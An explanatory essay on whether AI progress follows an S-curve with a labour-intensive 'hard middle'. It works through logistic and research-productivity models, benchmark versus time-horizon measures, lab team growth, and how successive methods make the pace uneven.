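# Is AI progress a steep S-curve with a hard middle, and why is its pace uneven?

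## What does it mean to say that AI progress follows an S-curve?

AI systems have improved quickly since about 2019, when developers began to train ever larger language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers chart this improvement to forecast future progress, and their forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve they think it follows. A curve that keeps steepening and one that will soon flatten can fit today's data about equally well but be very far apart in five years.

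An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off towards a ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two examples (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). The total number of cases in an epidemic usually follows an S-curve, and the airspeed record roughly does too, having climbed through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h. One hypothesis about AI is that capability follows a steep S-curve with a hard middle. On this view, early insights start the rise, each further gain in the middle takes large teams and much more research effort, and at the far end AI systems do most of the research. A related claim is that progress comes in bursts and lulls, whatever the overall shape. Both ideas are vaguer than they sound, and the curve is the easiest part to define precisely.

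### The logistic curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function, which Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time, and L is the ceiling. The steepness is set by k, and with a larger k the same rise takes fewer years. The inflection point is at t0, when y is half of L and growth per unit of time reaches its maximum, kL/4. Growth speeds up until t0 and slows afterward.

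The rate of growth at any moment is k·y·(1 − y/L). Dividing by y gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L), where the bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still to climb. Near the bottom, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve behaves like an exponential with rate k. The proportional rate is 0.9k at a tenth of the ceiling and 0.5k at half. It falls from the start, but only slightly while y is far below the ceiling.

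A quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year will, if it grows exponentially, reach 8 after three years, 32 after five and 1,024 after ten. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, it will reach 7.7, 25 and 92 over the same periods. After three years the two differ by only about 4%, which noisy data would hide. This is the main reason it is hard to estimate a ceiling from early measurements.

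The other common shapes have no ceiling. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so a quantity that goes from 1 to 2 in the first year reaches only 11 after ten years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time is constant. Hyperbolic growth is faster still. The formula 1/(1 − t/2) also goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, but its second doubling takes six months, its third takes three, and it reaches infinity at the end of the second year. No real quantity can do that, so the formula has to fail before then, but people use it to model runaway feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight candidate curves, from linear (the slowest) to hyperbolic (the fastest), against records of AI progress. One of them is effectively double-exponential, because it fits an exponential to a quantity whose logarithm the researchers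 had already taken.

### The same progress on different axes

Whether AI progress is linear, exponential or S-shaped depends on the chart's axes, and most discussions use one of two vertical axes.

One measure is the time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines as the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates it from software tasks and puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update.

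The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Its zero and unit are conventions, much like those of an IQ scale. For example, Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and scores 150 on the current one.

A worked example shows how much the choice of measure can change the apparent shape of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, models a benchmark score as σ(α(C − D)). C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions range in difficulty, and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues found that the best models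 gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and they fitted a formula that converts capability to a time horizon in minutes, exp(3.69C − 4.58). The example starts from GPT-4, at 1.60 on their scale, assumes that capability rises by exactly 0.55 a year, and uses an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.70 and slope 4.

| Years after GPT-4 | Capability | Score on the invented benchmark | Time horizon |
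|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 10% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 90% | 28 hours |
| 4 | 3.80 | 99% | 210 hours |

The capability column rises in a straight line. The benchmark scores follow an S-curve, with yearly gains of 9, 40, 40 and 9 points, so someone who followed only that benchmark would report a breakthrough in the second and third years and a stall in the fourth. The time horizon grows about 7.6-fold every year, so it curves upwards on an ordinary axis, and the final year adds more than six times the previous year's level. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the time horizon is also a straight line.

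When percentage scores flatten, it doesn't necessarily mean that AI itself is slowing, because the test caps the score at 100%. In the table, capability rises by 0.55 units in both the third and fourth years, but the score rises forty points in the third and only nine in the fourth. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 Substack essay, rightly criticizes a set of charts in which Ethan Mollick, a management professor, had drawn exponential curves through benchmark results. On one benchmark, GDPval, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days and was due to pass 100% in April 2026, after which AI would have beaten human experts more than 100% of the time. But the essay then wrongly treats the flattening of such scores as evidence that AI itself is slowing.

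Lewis argues that none of the columns shows the real shape of progress. In Lewis's account, the straight line of Epoch's index and the upward curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and the data can't show which transformation is correct. The index assumes that scores follow a logistic function of capability, and this assumption sets the size of its units, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Minutes are no better as a direct measure of ability. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, that one release would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Taking logarithms removes this problem but leaves a smaller one. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and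 found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Lewis calls this a counsel of despair, which is nearly right for questions about curvature, but some features of progress don't depend on the scale. Stretching or squeezing an axis doesn't change the order of the models, and a complete standstill remains a standstill. The inflection point, however, may not survive the change. The logarithm of a logistic curve, for example, starts with slope k and gradually flattens, with no moment of fastest growth. A date for the inflection point of AI progress therefore means little unless the axis is specified.

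On some measures, the curve of AI progress could flatten even while ability is speeding up. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. The score has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects gains to shrink as models approach it, and each small gain to correspond to a larger leap in intelligence.

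Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, also misses a great deal because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) stressed in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it does not register the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns from rewards to write code or solve problems. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported Kaplan's comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Stretching an axis cannot reconcile the two rankings, because they put the models in a different order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and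 GPT-5.2 are almost level on the loss chart, although nearly three years separate them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Even an accurate loss chart, though, can show a long plateau over years in which the time horizon doubled repeatedly.

The shape of the curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of capability, and that spending rises tenfold every two years. Plotted against time, capability rises in a straight line at half a unit a year. Plotted against dollars, the same progress looks like near-stagnation: if the first unit takes an extra $9 million, the next takes $90 million and the one after that $900 million. If spending began to grow more slowly, capability would also rise more slowly over time, even though research had become no harder. The same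 argument applies if the axis measures research effort, meaning the people, AI labour and experiments that go into improving AI, instead of dollars.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that AI progress follows an S-curve may mean that it must eventually end, that it is slowing now, or that the middle of the curve is hard. Each claim needs its own evidence, and much confusion comes from defending one with arguments for another.

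The claim that AI progress must end somewhere is close to a truism, because physical and practical limits eventually stop every process. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants this. But the claim doesn't specify how high the ceiling is or when AI will reach it. It would be true whether AI leveled off next year or far above human ability.

The claim that AI progress is already slowing is stronger than the claim that it will slow eventually, and data can refute it. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, using the time horizons themselves rather than their logarithms. They found an inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote, whereas METR's own fit had placed it far in the future. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they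 said that data alone could not rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* nonetheless lists their curve first among slowdowns that forecasters announced too early, because the next model released departed from it. The same list includes official projections of solar power, which predicted year after year that new installations would level off, while installations kept growing. The failed date is not evidence against an eventual ceiling, but the certainty of a ceiling was never a reason to place the inflection point in June 2025.

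A plain S-curve plotted against time shows something close to the opposite of a hard middle, because growth is fastest at the midpoint. Growth there is kL/4 a year, nearly three times the rate at a tenth of the ceiling. In the table above, 80 of the 98 points come in the two middle years.

A "hard" middle can mean that each gain in that part of the curve takes far more research effort than earlier gains did. Capability would then keep rising from year to year only because teams, budgets and computing power grew quickly enough to supply that effort. Testing this requires a record of how much research effort each improvement took, because a chart of capability against time doesn't show effort.

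"Hard" can also mean slow. In this version, progress is quick at first, slows for a long time, and then speeds up again once AI systems do much of the research. Plotted against time, that shape is not an S. It looks more like an S with its axes swapped, steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, or like two S-curves with a gap before the second rises. If this version is right, progress would plateau for a time. But a plateau on one measure would be weak evidence for it, because the loss chart has a plateau of nearly three years that Anthropic's index does not share.

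## Why might the middle of the curve be hard and need large teams?

Nobody seems to have set out the hard-middle hypothesis in one place. Its parts come from writers who were mostly arguing about other questions, usually whether AI systems will soon improve themselves at explosive speed. In the combined account, a few people first find an idea that works. Large teams then spend years on engineering, data and integration (getting many separate improvements to work in one system). Finally, AI systems take over the work or progress reaches a ceiling.

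The blog post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* explains why early gains should be easy. When Facebook was new, its developers could make huge improvements by building core features, but later improvements were harder to find. Small teams have made similar gains in AI. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two gaming graphics cards and won the field's main contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's language models.

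The work that follows such ideas is easier to divide, so a large team gets through it faster. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes research staff who adjust training settings, run thousands of tests and compare models' outputs. Developers also correct particular weaknesses by building training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Reed (2026) says in *The Goodhart Singularity* that each environment takes one engineer about a week and patches one failure. At that rate, patching a thousand failures would take one engineer about twenty years, or 250 engineers about a month.

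The handover of AI research to AI has begun but is far from complete. Several leading labs report that AI generates most of their new code, according to the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Not everyone expects a distinct middle. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, a 2024 blog post, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the computing power needed for different tasks follows a log-normal distribution. On a logarithmic axis, the tasks form a bell curve, and exponentially growing computing power moves along that axis at constant speed. If it starts two standard deviations below the average and advances by one per period, the share of tasks within reach goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and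 98%. This is an S-curve with the fastest gains in the middle, although each step still multiplies the computing needed.

### How fast progress can hide rising difficulty

Economists have a standard way to relate research effort to results. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls it the Jones model, after the economist Charles Jones. For AI software it reads:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

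A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When β is zero, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate. When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate a fixed team can achieve.

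For A to grow at a steady rate g, the right-hand side must stay constant. A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg, so L^λ must grow at βg and L at βg/λ. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so effort must grow at rate g/r. When effort grows at a steady rate, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses r to examine whether progress could sustain itself once AI supplies the effort.

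The next table shows what it takes to triple efficiency every year for five years, starting with a team of ten. It measures effort by headcount and leaves out computing power.

| r | Growth in effort needed each year | Team after five years | Effort for each doubling of efficiency, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9-fold | about 590,000 | 4 times |
| 1 | 3-fold | 2,430 | 2 times |
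| 2 | 1.7-fold | 156 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 1.2-fold | 30 | 1.15 times |

In every row, an outsider who watched only the software would see efficiency triple each year, for a 243-fold gain in all. With r = 1, sustaining that pace requires the team to triple every year too. If the team instead stayed at ten, with λ and β both equal to 1, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year rather than by the same multiple. After five years, it would be only about 6.5 times its starting level, and its growth would have slowed to about 17% a year.

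The formula has no hard middle, because improvements get harder from the start whenever β is above zero. The middle is hard only in the sense that the work has become too much for a few people and AI can't yet do it. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, r itself would fall during the middle phase, so the effort needed for each doubling would rise faster than before. Testing this would require estimates of r for separate periods, which are much harder to obtain than one average over many years. A new method could also lower the effort needed by opening up its own run of easy gains.

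### What other fields show

The best-known measurement of rising research effort comes from computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing chip companies' total research spending by the pay of skilled workers. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research input as it had in 1971, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* recounts.

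Those figures allow a rough estimate of r. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the 43 years to 2014, while effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. So r was about 5, as in the bottom row of the table, and each doubling of transistor counts took about 15% more effort than the one before. Chips are the textbook example of ideas getting harder to find, yet the difficulty rose slowly enough for a growing industry to keep up for four decades. The hard-middle hypothesis requires difficulty to rise faster than it did for chips, which means a lower r.

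Rising effort doesn't have to mean larger teams, since the same number of people could work for longer. Benjamin Jones, another economist, has offered a reason why teams grow. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he compares research to walking down a hallway of closed doors, where looking behind each door takes effort. His earlier work on the "burden of knowledge" is about what people must learn before they reach the hallway. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they study for longer, specialise more narrowly, and need colleagues who know the rest. In a 2009 paper on US patents, Jones found all three trends: inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, they switched fields less often, and the average number of inventors per patent rose by about a third between 1975 and 1999.

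That change is slow compared with AI, where a lab can double its staff in a year. The burden of knowledge may explain why an AI lab needs specialists in chips, networking, data and training methods, but it can hardly explain how fast the labs have grown.

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to test how team size relates to the type of work produced. They counted work as disruptive if later work cited it without its sources, as if it had replaced them, and as developing if later work cited both. As teams grew from one member to fifty, papers fell by about 70 percentiles in disruptiveness, patents by 30 and software by 50. The pattern held when the researchers compared work by the same people in teams of different sizes.

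This fits the first two phases well, in which small groups open up a line of work and large ones build it out. It's weaker evidence that the second phase is *hard*, because citations show what kind of contribution a team made rather than how difficult the work was. A large team might be extending old ideas because funders prefer safe projects.

### How AI teams have grown

The papers that introduced OpenAI's GPT models had four authors in 2018 (GPT-1), six in 2019 (GPT-2) and 31 in 2020 (GPT-3). The GPT-4 report of 2023 credits more than 250 people. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000.

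From GPT-1 to GPT-4 the author count rose more than sixtyfold in under five years, but part of the rise comes from a change in who is listed. GPT-1 was a research paper, while GPT-4 was also a product launch, and its credits include people who worked on communications, finance and legal questions. Google's list includes contributors from across a very large organisation. Author counts therefore overstate the growth in research effort, probably by a lot, although four people could not have built GPT-4.

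*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, says each leading US lab has a workforce in the single-digit thousands. It predicts that the effective workforce will grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. If so, headcount will soon be a poor measure of research effort, just when it would be most useful, in the third phase of the hypothesis.

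*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a November 2026 analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. That spending includes computing power as well as staff. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

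This is the most direct evidence for a hard middle, and it comes from AI itself rather than from chips or patents. But on a logarithmic scale of efficiency, the research needed for each step rises for any r in the table, even the favorable value of 5, so the hypothesis depends on how steeply it rises. Total research spending also covers both the search for better methods and the purchase of bigger training runs, and only the search belongs in the formula for software efficiency.

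It is hard to tell whether Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sped up because it spent more on computing or because AI contributed to its research. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that its spending on computing had grown even faster. METR guesses, in a passage Smith quotes, that AI's contribution to the research explains most of the speed-up. If the critics are right, Anthropic was paying more for each improvement, whereas METR's explanation would mean that AI had become a new source of research effort alongside the company's staff.

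### Work that does not divide

Besides building training environments one by one, some of the work in the middle phase is finding techniques that work at large scale and work together. A technique that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and some techniques help only at large scale, so small tests miss them. Techniques can also conflict. For example, one improvement may need the model's internal data in a certain format, while another speeds up training by keeping the data in a different format that suits the chip. The team then has to drop one or find a clever way to combine them. A frontier training run involves many such choices, from the learning method to the wiring between chips, and changing one can cause problems with many others. A wrong choice can waste millions of dollars' worth of computing.

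On this argument, a lab needs people who can reason across the whole stack of software and hardware, and it can't replace one of them with ten who each know a single layer. The middle of the curve would then be hard, but a larger team would only partly help. Some evidence supports this. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations, and Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that could get the same results from a few hundred ordinary engineers would presumably hire them instead.

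The opposite view is that ideas and judgement are fairly common and good, fast engineering is scarce. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* leans towards this view, since it assumes that much AI research reduces to software engineering. The two views are partly compatible, because a lab with thousands of staff may have a small core that decides what goes into the next model and a much larger group that tests options and keeps the machines running. Such a lab has a low λ in the formula, because doubling the larger group does little to help the core.

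Groups of AI agents show a similar split. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) reviewed experiments in which many agents work in parallel. More agents got through many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly as the number of agents rose. The results suggest that adding workers speeds up a long list of separate jobs more than it helps with one difficult problem. Patching failures is more like the long list, and designing a training run is more like the single problem. These results may not apply to teams of people, and agents may learn to cooperate better.

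Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that labs are held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times more computing power. Taken literally, that guess means the pace of progress rises with computing power raised to the power of 0.7, which is a high return. On this view, the middle of the curve needs large budgets, and large teams accompany those budgets.

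It is unclear whether extra people could make up for a shortage of computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted production functions to data on staff and research computing at four AI labs from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Data from only four labs over one decade were not enough to show which version was right.

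### The case for small teams

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most developed case against a long, labour-intensive middle. Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, to come from a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain. He guesses that once this approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of research. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same stretch.

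The human brain has one basic design, simple enough for the genome to encode, and it let people invent farming, science and computers without being redesigned for each. From this, Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack, so their developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and labour. A person who wants to learn industrial design doesn't need a research team to adapt their brain to it. An AI with the right core wouldn't either, and most of the work that fills the middle phase would disappear.

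Byrnes argues that the path from "impressive" to "superintelligent" would be short. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but, in Byrnes's view, naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. Once such a system reached the level of a skilled human, which would take a lot of work, going far beyond that level would take little more. Byrnes also argues that a slow middle would require a bottleneck that allows impressive results but blocks superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

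Byrnes expects the early stage to take most of the effort, though few people notice because it produces nothing impressive, and the middle to take almost none. People have already worked on brain-like learning for decades and spent billions of dollars without success. So the disagreement is partly about which stage is hard, since the three-phase hypothesis has an easy start and a hard middle.

Others find the bottleneck argument unconvincing. A critic replying to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, argues that the usual reasons to expect gradual progress also apply to new approaches. Better-funded groups would get a crude version working on a large cluster first. Byrnes thinks a gaming graphics card will be enough to train a superintelligence. The critic replies that more than a year before anyone could do that, someone would have used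 far more computing to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. This reply works only if more computing can make up for a cruder method. It has done so for language models, but Byrnes expects performance to depend on computing differently in the next approach.

Byrnes expected language models to remain everyday research tools, limited by what people already know, but later events have weakened that premise. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in a passage Smith quotes. No human had found the proof, so it went beyond existing human knowledge. A different approach that needs far fewer resources may still exist. But the labour-intensive route has gone further than Byrnes thought it could, so the world may never need that other approach to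 get through the middle of the curve.

Small teams have also reached the frontier, or close to it, without any new paradigm. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with roughly 200 staff, released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI, which employed many times more people, had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier. R1 is good evidence that a lab doesn't need thousands of staff to build a frontier model. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of discovery, because a follower can make the same progress for a fraction of what the leader spent. DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked and could build on a large body of published research. It also had thousands of advanced chips.

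### Difficulty or money?

Labs would probably hire more people whenever they had more money, whether or not research had become harder, so growing teams don't show that it has. In the production function, a record of steady growth gives only the ratio of λ to β. If a lab triples both its staff and its software efficiency every year, then r = 1. That record fits λ = β = 1, where the new staff are essential and each doubling of efficiency halves the progress a fixed team can make. It fits equally well with λ = β = 0.1, where improvements have barely become harder and most of the new staff add very little.

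The two explanations predict different results when staffing changes for a reason unrelated to the research. If the lab suddenly lost half its staff, its rate of progress would fall by half with both exponents at 1, but by only 7% with both at 0.1. Funding crises, mass resignations and limits on chip exports provide imperfect tests of this kind, because the people who resign are rarely a random sample and export limits cut computing power rather than labour. Comparing labs of different sizes has a similar problem, because the labs that attract the most money may also have the best ideas.

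Experiments would give cleaner evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on flawed data and that researchers should generate better evidence. A lab could, for instance, ask twenty teams to improve the same training procedure, randomly assign them different numbers of people and amounts of computing, and compare the efficiency gains after three months. That would give separate estimates of the effects of labour and computing. It would reveal less about integrating techniques, because the hardest conflicts between them appear only in the largest training runs, and no lab is going to do twenty of those for an experiment.

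The labs' own records could fill part of that gap. They would need to show, for each type of method, the staff time, AI labour and computing used for each improvement, including failed experiments. If teams are growing because the work is getting harder, the total resources used per doubling of efficiency should rise even in projects with flat budgets. If teams are growing because labs have more money, that rise should appear mainly in projects whose budgets jumped. Outsiders can't currently check either prediction. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the labs have automated, how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

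Testing Byrnes's view would require evidence from small groups working on approaches other than language models. Even complete records from today's labs would not test it, since Byrnes agrees that language models take enormous effort. If a small group went from toy demonstrations to outperforming the leading models within two years, on modest hardware, Byrnes would be largely right. If a new approach instead produced useful but limited systems, and then needed thousands of people to improve them, it would have a hard middle too.

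## How do successive methods add up to an uneven pace?

New methods can restart slowing progress. If each one brings quick gains at first and smaller ones later, the record of AI progress combines several S-curves, one for each method generation (a family of techniques with its own run of gains). The combined curve can climb steadily for years even as each method levels off, but it can also stall if the next method comes late.

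Language models have gone through three overlapping generations so far. Scaled pretraining, or training ever larger models on ever more text, produced GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The newest generation is agents. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the "agent harness", a program such as Codex or Claude Code that breaks a large project into tasks small enough for a model to handle.

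OpenAI's pretraining loss shows one of the handovers between methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes that during the loss's long plateau, from 2023 to late 2025, almost all of the company's progress came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computing. The steep stretch covers less than a year of one company's models, so the factor of seven is rough. Still, progress in pretraining sped up after the method seemed to have reached its limit, which can't happen on a single S-curve with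 a fixed ceiling.

### Multiplying S-curves

The shape of the combined curve depends on whether the gains from different methods add or multiply. Ge and colleagues, whose logistic fit put the inflection point in June 2025, assume they multiply. They model capability as the strength of the base model, which comes mostly from pretraining, times a bonus for reasoning. The history of reasoning models gives this some support. OpenAI says GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, and this motivated the work on reasoning models. A much weaker base model would presumably have gained less from the same training.

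Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case, in which n S-curves multiply together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function with steepness 1 and ceiling 1. The curves pass their inflection points at times α, 2α, ..., nα, and the theorem requires α to be at least 2 so that these points are spread out. The product grows exponentially before time 0, like e^(nx), and then its growth slows in stages. By time nα, it has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple after that.

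The proof sorts the curves, at any given moment, by whether they have passed their inflection points. The product of those that have passed is between a quarter and 1, so their further growth can raise the overall product by at most a factor of four. Each curve well short of its inflection point is still almost exponential and adds about 1 to the growth rate of the overall product. (The logarithm of a product is a sum, so proportional growth rates add.) The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of curves that have yet to pass their inflection points. The next table shows this for three curves with α = 4, which pass their inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

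| Time | Growth rate of curve 1 | Curve 2 | Curve 3 | Total | Growth per unit of time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 20-fold |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 7.4-fold |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 2.7-fold |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.0 | almost none |

The logarithmic growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 as each part saturates. The doubling time triples between the first row and the third, so the middle stretch isn't exponential in the usual sense, though Ge and colleagues describe it as exponential growth with a shrinking base. The rate would stay at 3 only if a new curve started growing each time an old one saturated, so they conclude that exponential progress needs new breakthroughs.

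In the theorem, all the curves grow from the beginning, including those that mature last, but a method can't grow before someone invents it. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data avoids this problem because a model without reasoning gets no bonus. That version is more realistic but also much bumpier, because a method contributes nothing until it arrives, then a lot in a short time, then very little.

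They also say the assumption that gains multiply still needs testing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports such a test on small language models. If the improvements studied had multiplied, they would have reduced the computing needed 21.7-fold. Combined in one model, they reduced it 7.9-fold. Most were refinements of a single generation of methods, which may interfere with each other more than pretraining and reasoning do. But if gains from successive generations also overlap, steady growth would need more generations or larger gains from each.

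### When the next method comes late

Suppose each of three methods multiplies capability by ten as soon as it arrives. The total gain after three years is the same whether the methods arrive at yearly intervals or after gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 years.

| Years from start | Capability with one method a year | Capability with gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
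| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column, a forecaster who extrapolated from the first year would expect capability to reach a million by the end of the third, which is a thousand times too high, while one who extrapolated from the second year would expect no growth. But the methods in the two columns differ only in their timing.

Real methods take time to deliver their full gains, which makes the pace less uneven. If each tenfold gain in the uneven case were spread evenly over the year after the method arrived, the first two gains would overlap and the flat stretch would shrink from two years to one. If a method's gain were spread over three years, there would be no flat stretch.

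How uneven progress is also depends on the size of each improvement. If methods worth a factor of ten arrive at random, once a year on average, about one two-year period in seven will contain none. If the same progress came instead from a hundred small improvements a year, each worth about 2.3%, annual growth would be between roughly 8-fold and 13-fold in two years out of three, and a flat year would be practically impossible. Many small improvements therefore produce a smooth trend, but only if they are independent. A hundred refinements of the same underlying method may all stop producing gains at the same time, in which case they behave like one big step.

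### Aircraft, lamps and batteries

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how propellers and then turbojets raised the airspeed record, each improving until it reached its limits and a better technology replaced it. The sequence ended because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor. An SR-71 spy plane set the current record in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had reached about 7,270 km/h nine years earlier. So even a long run of successful replacements doesn't guarantee another.

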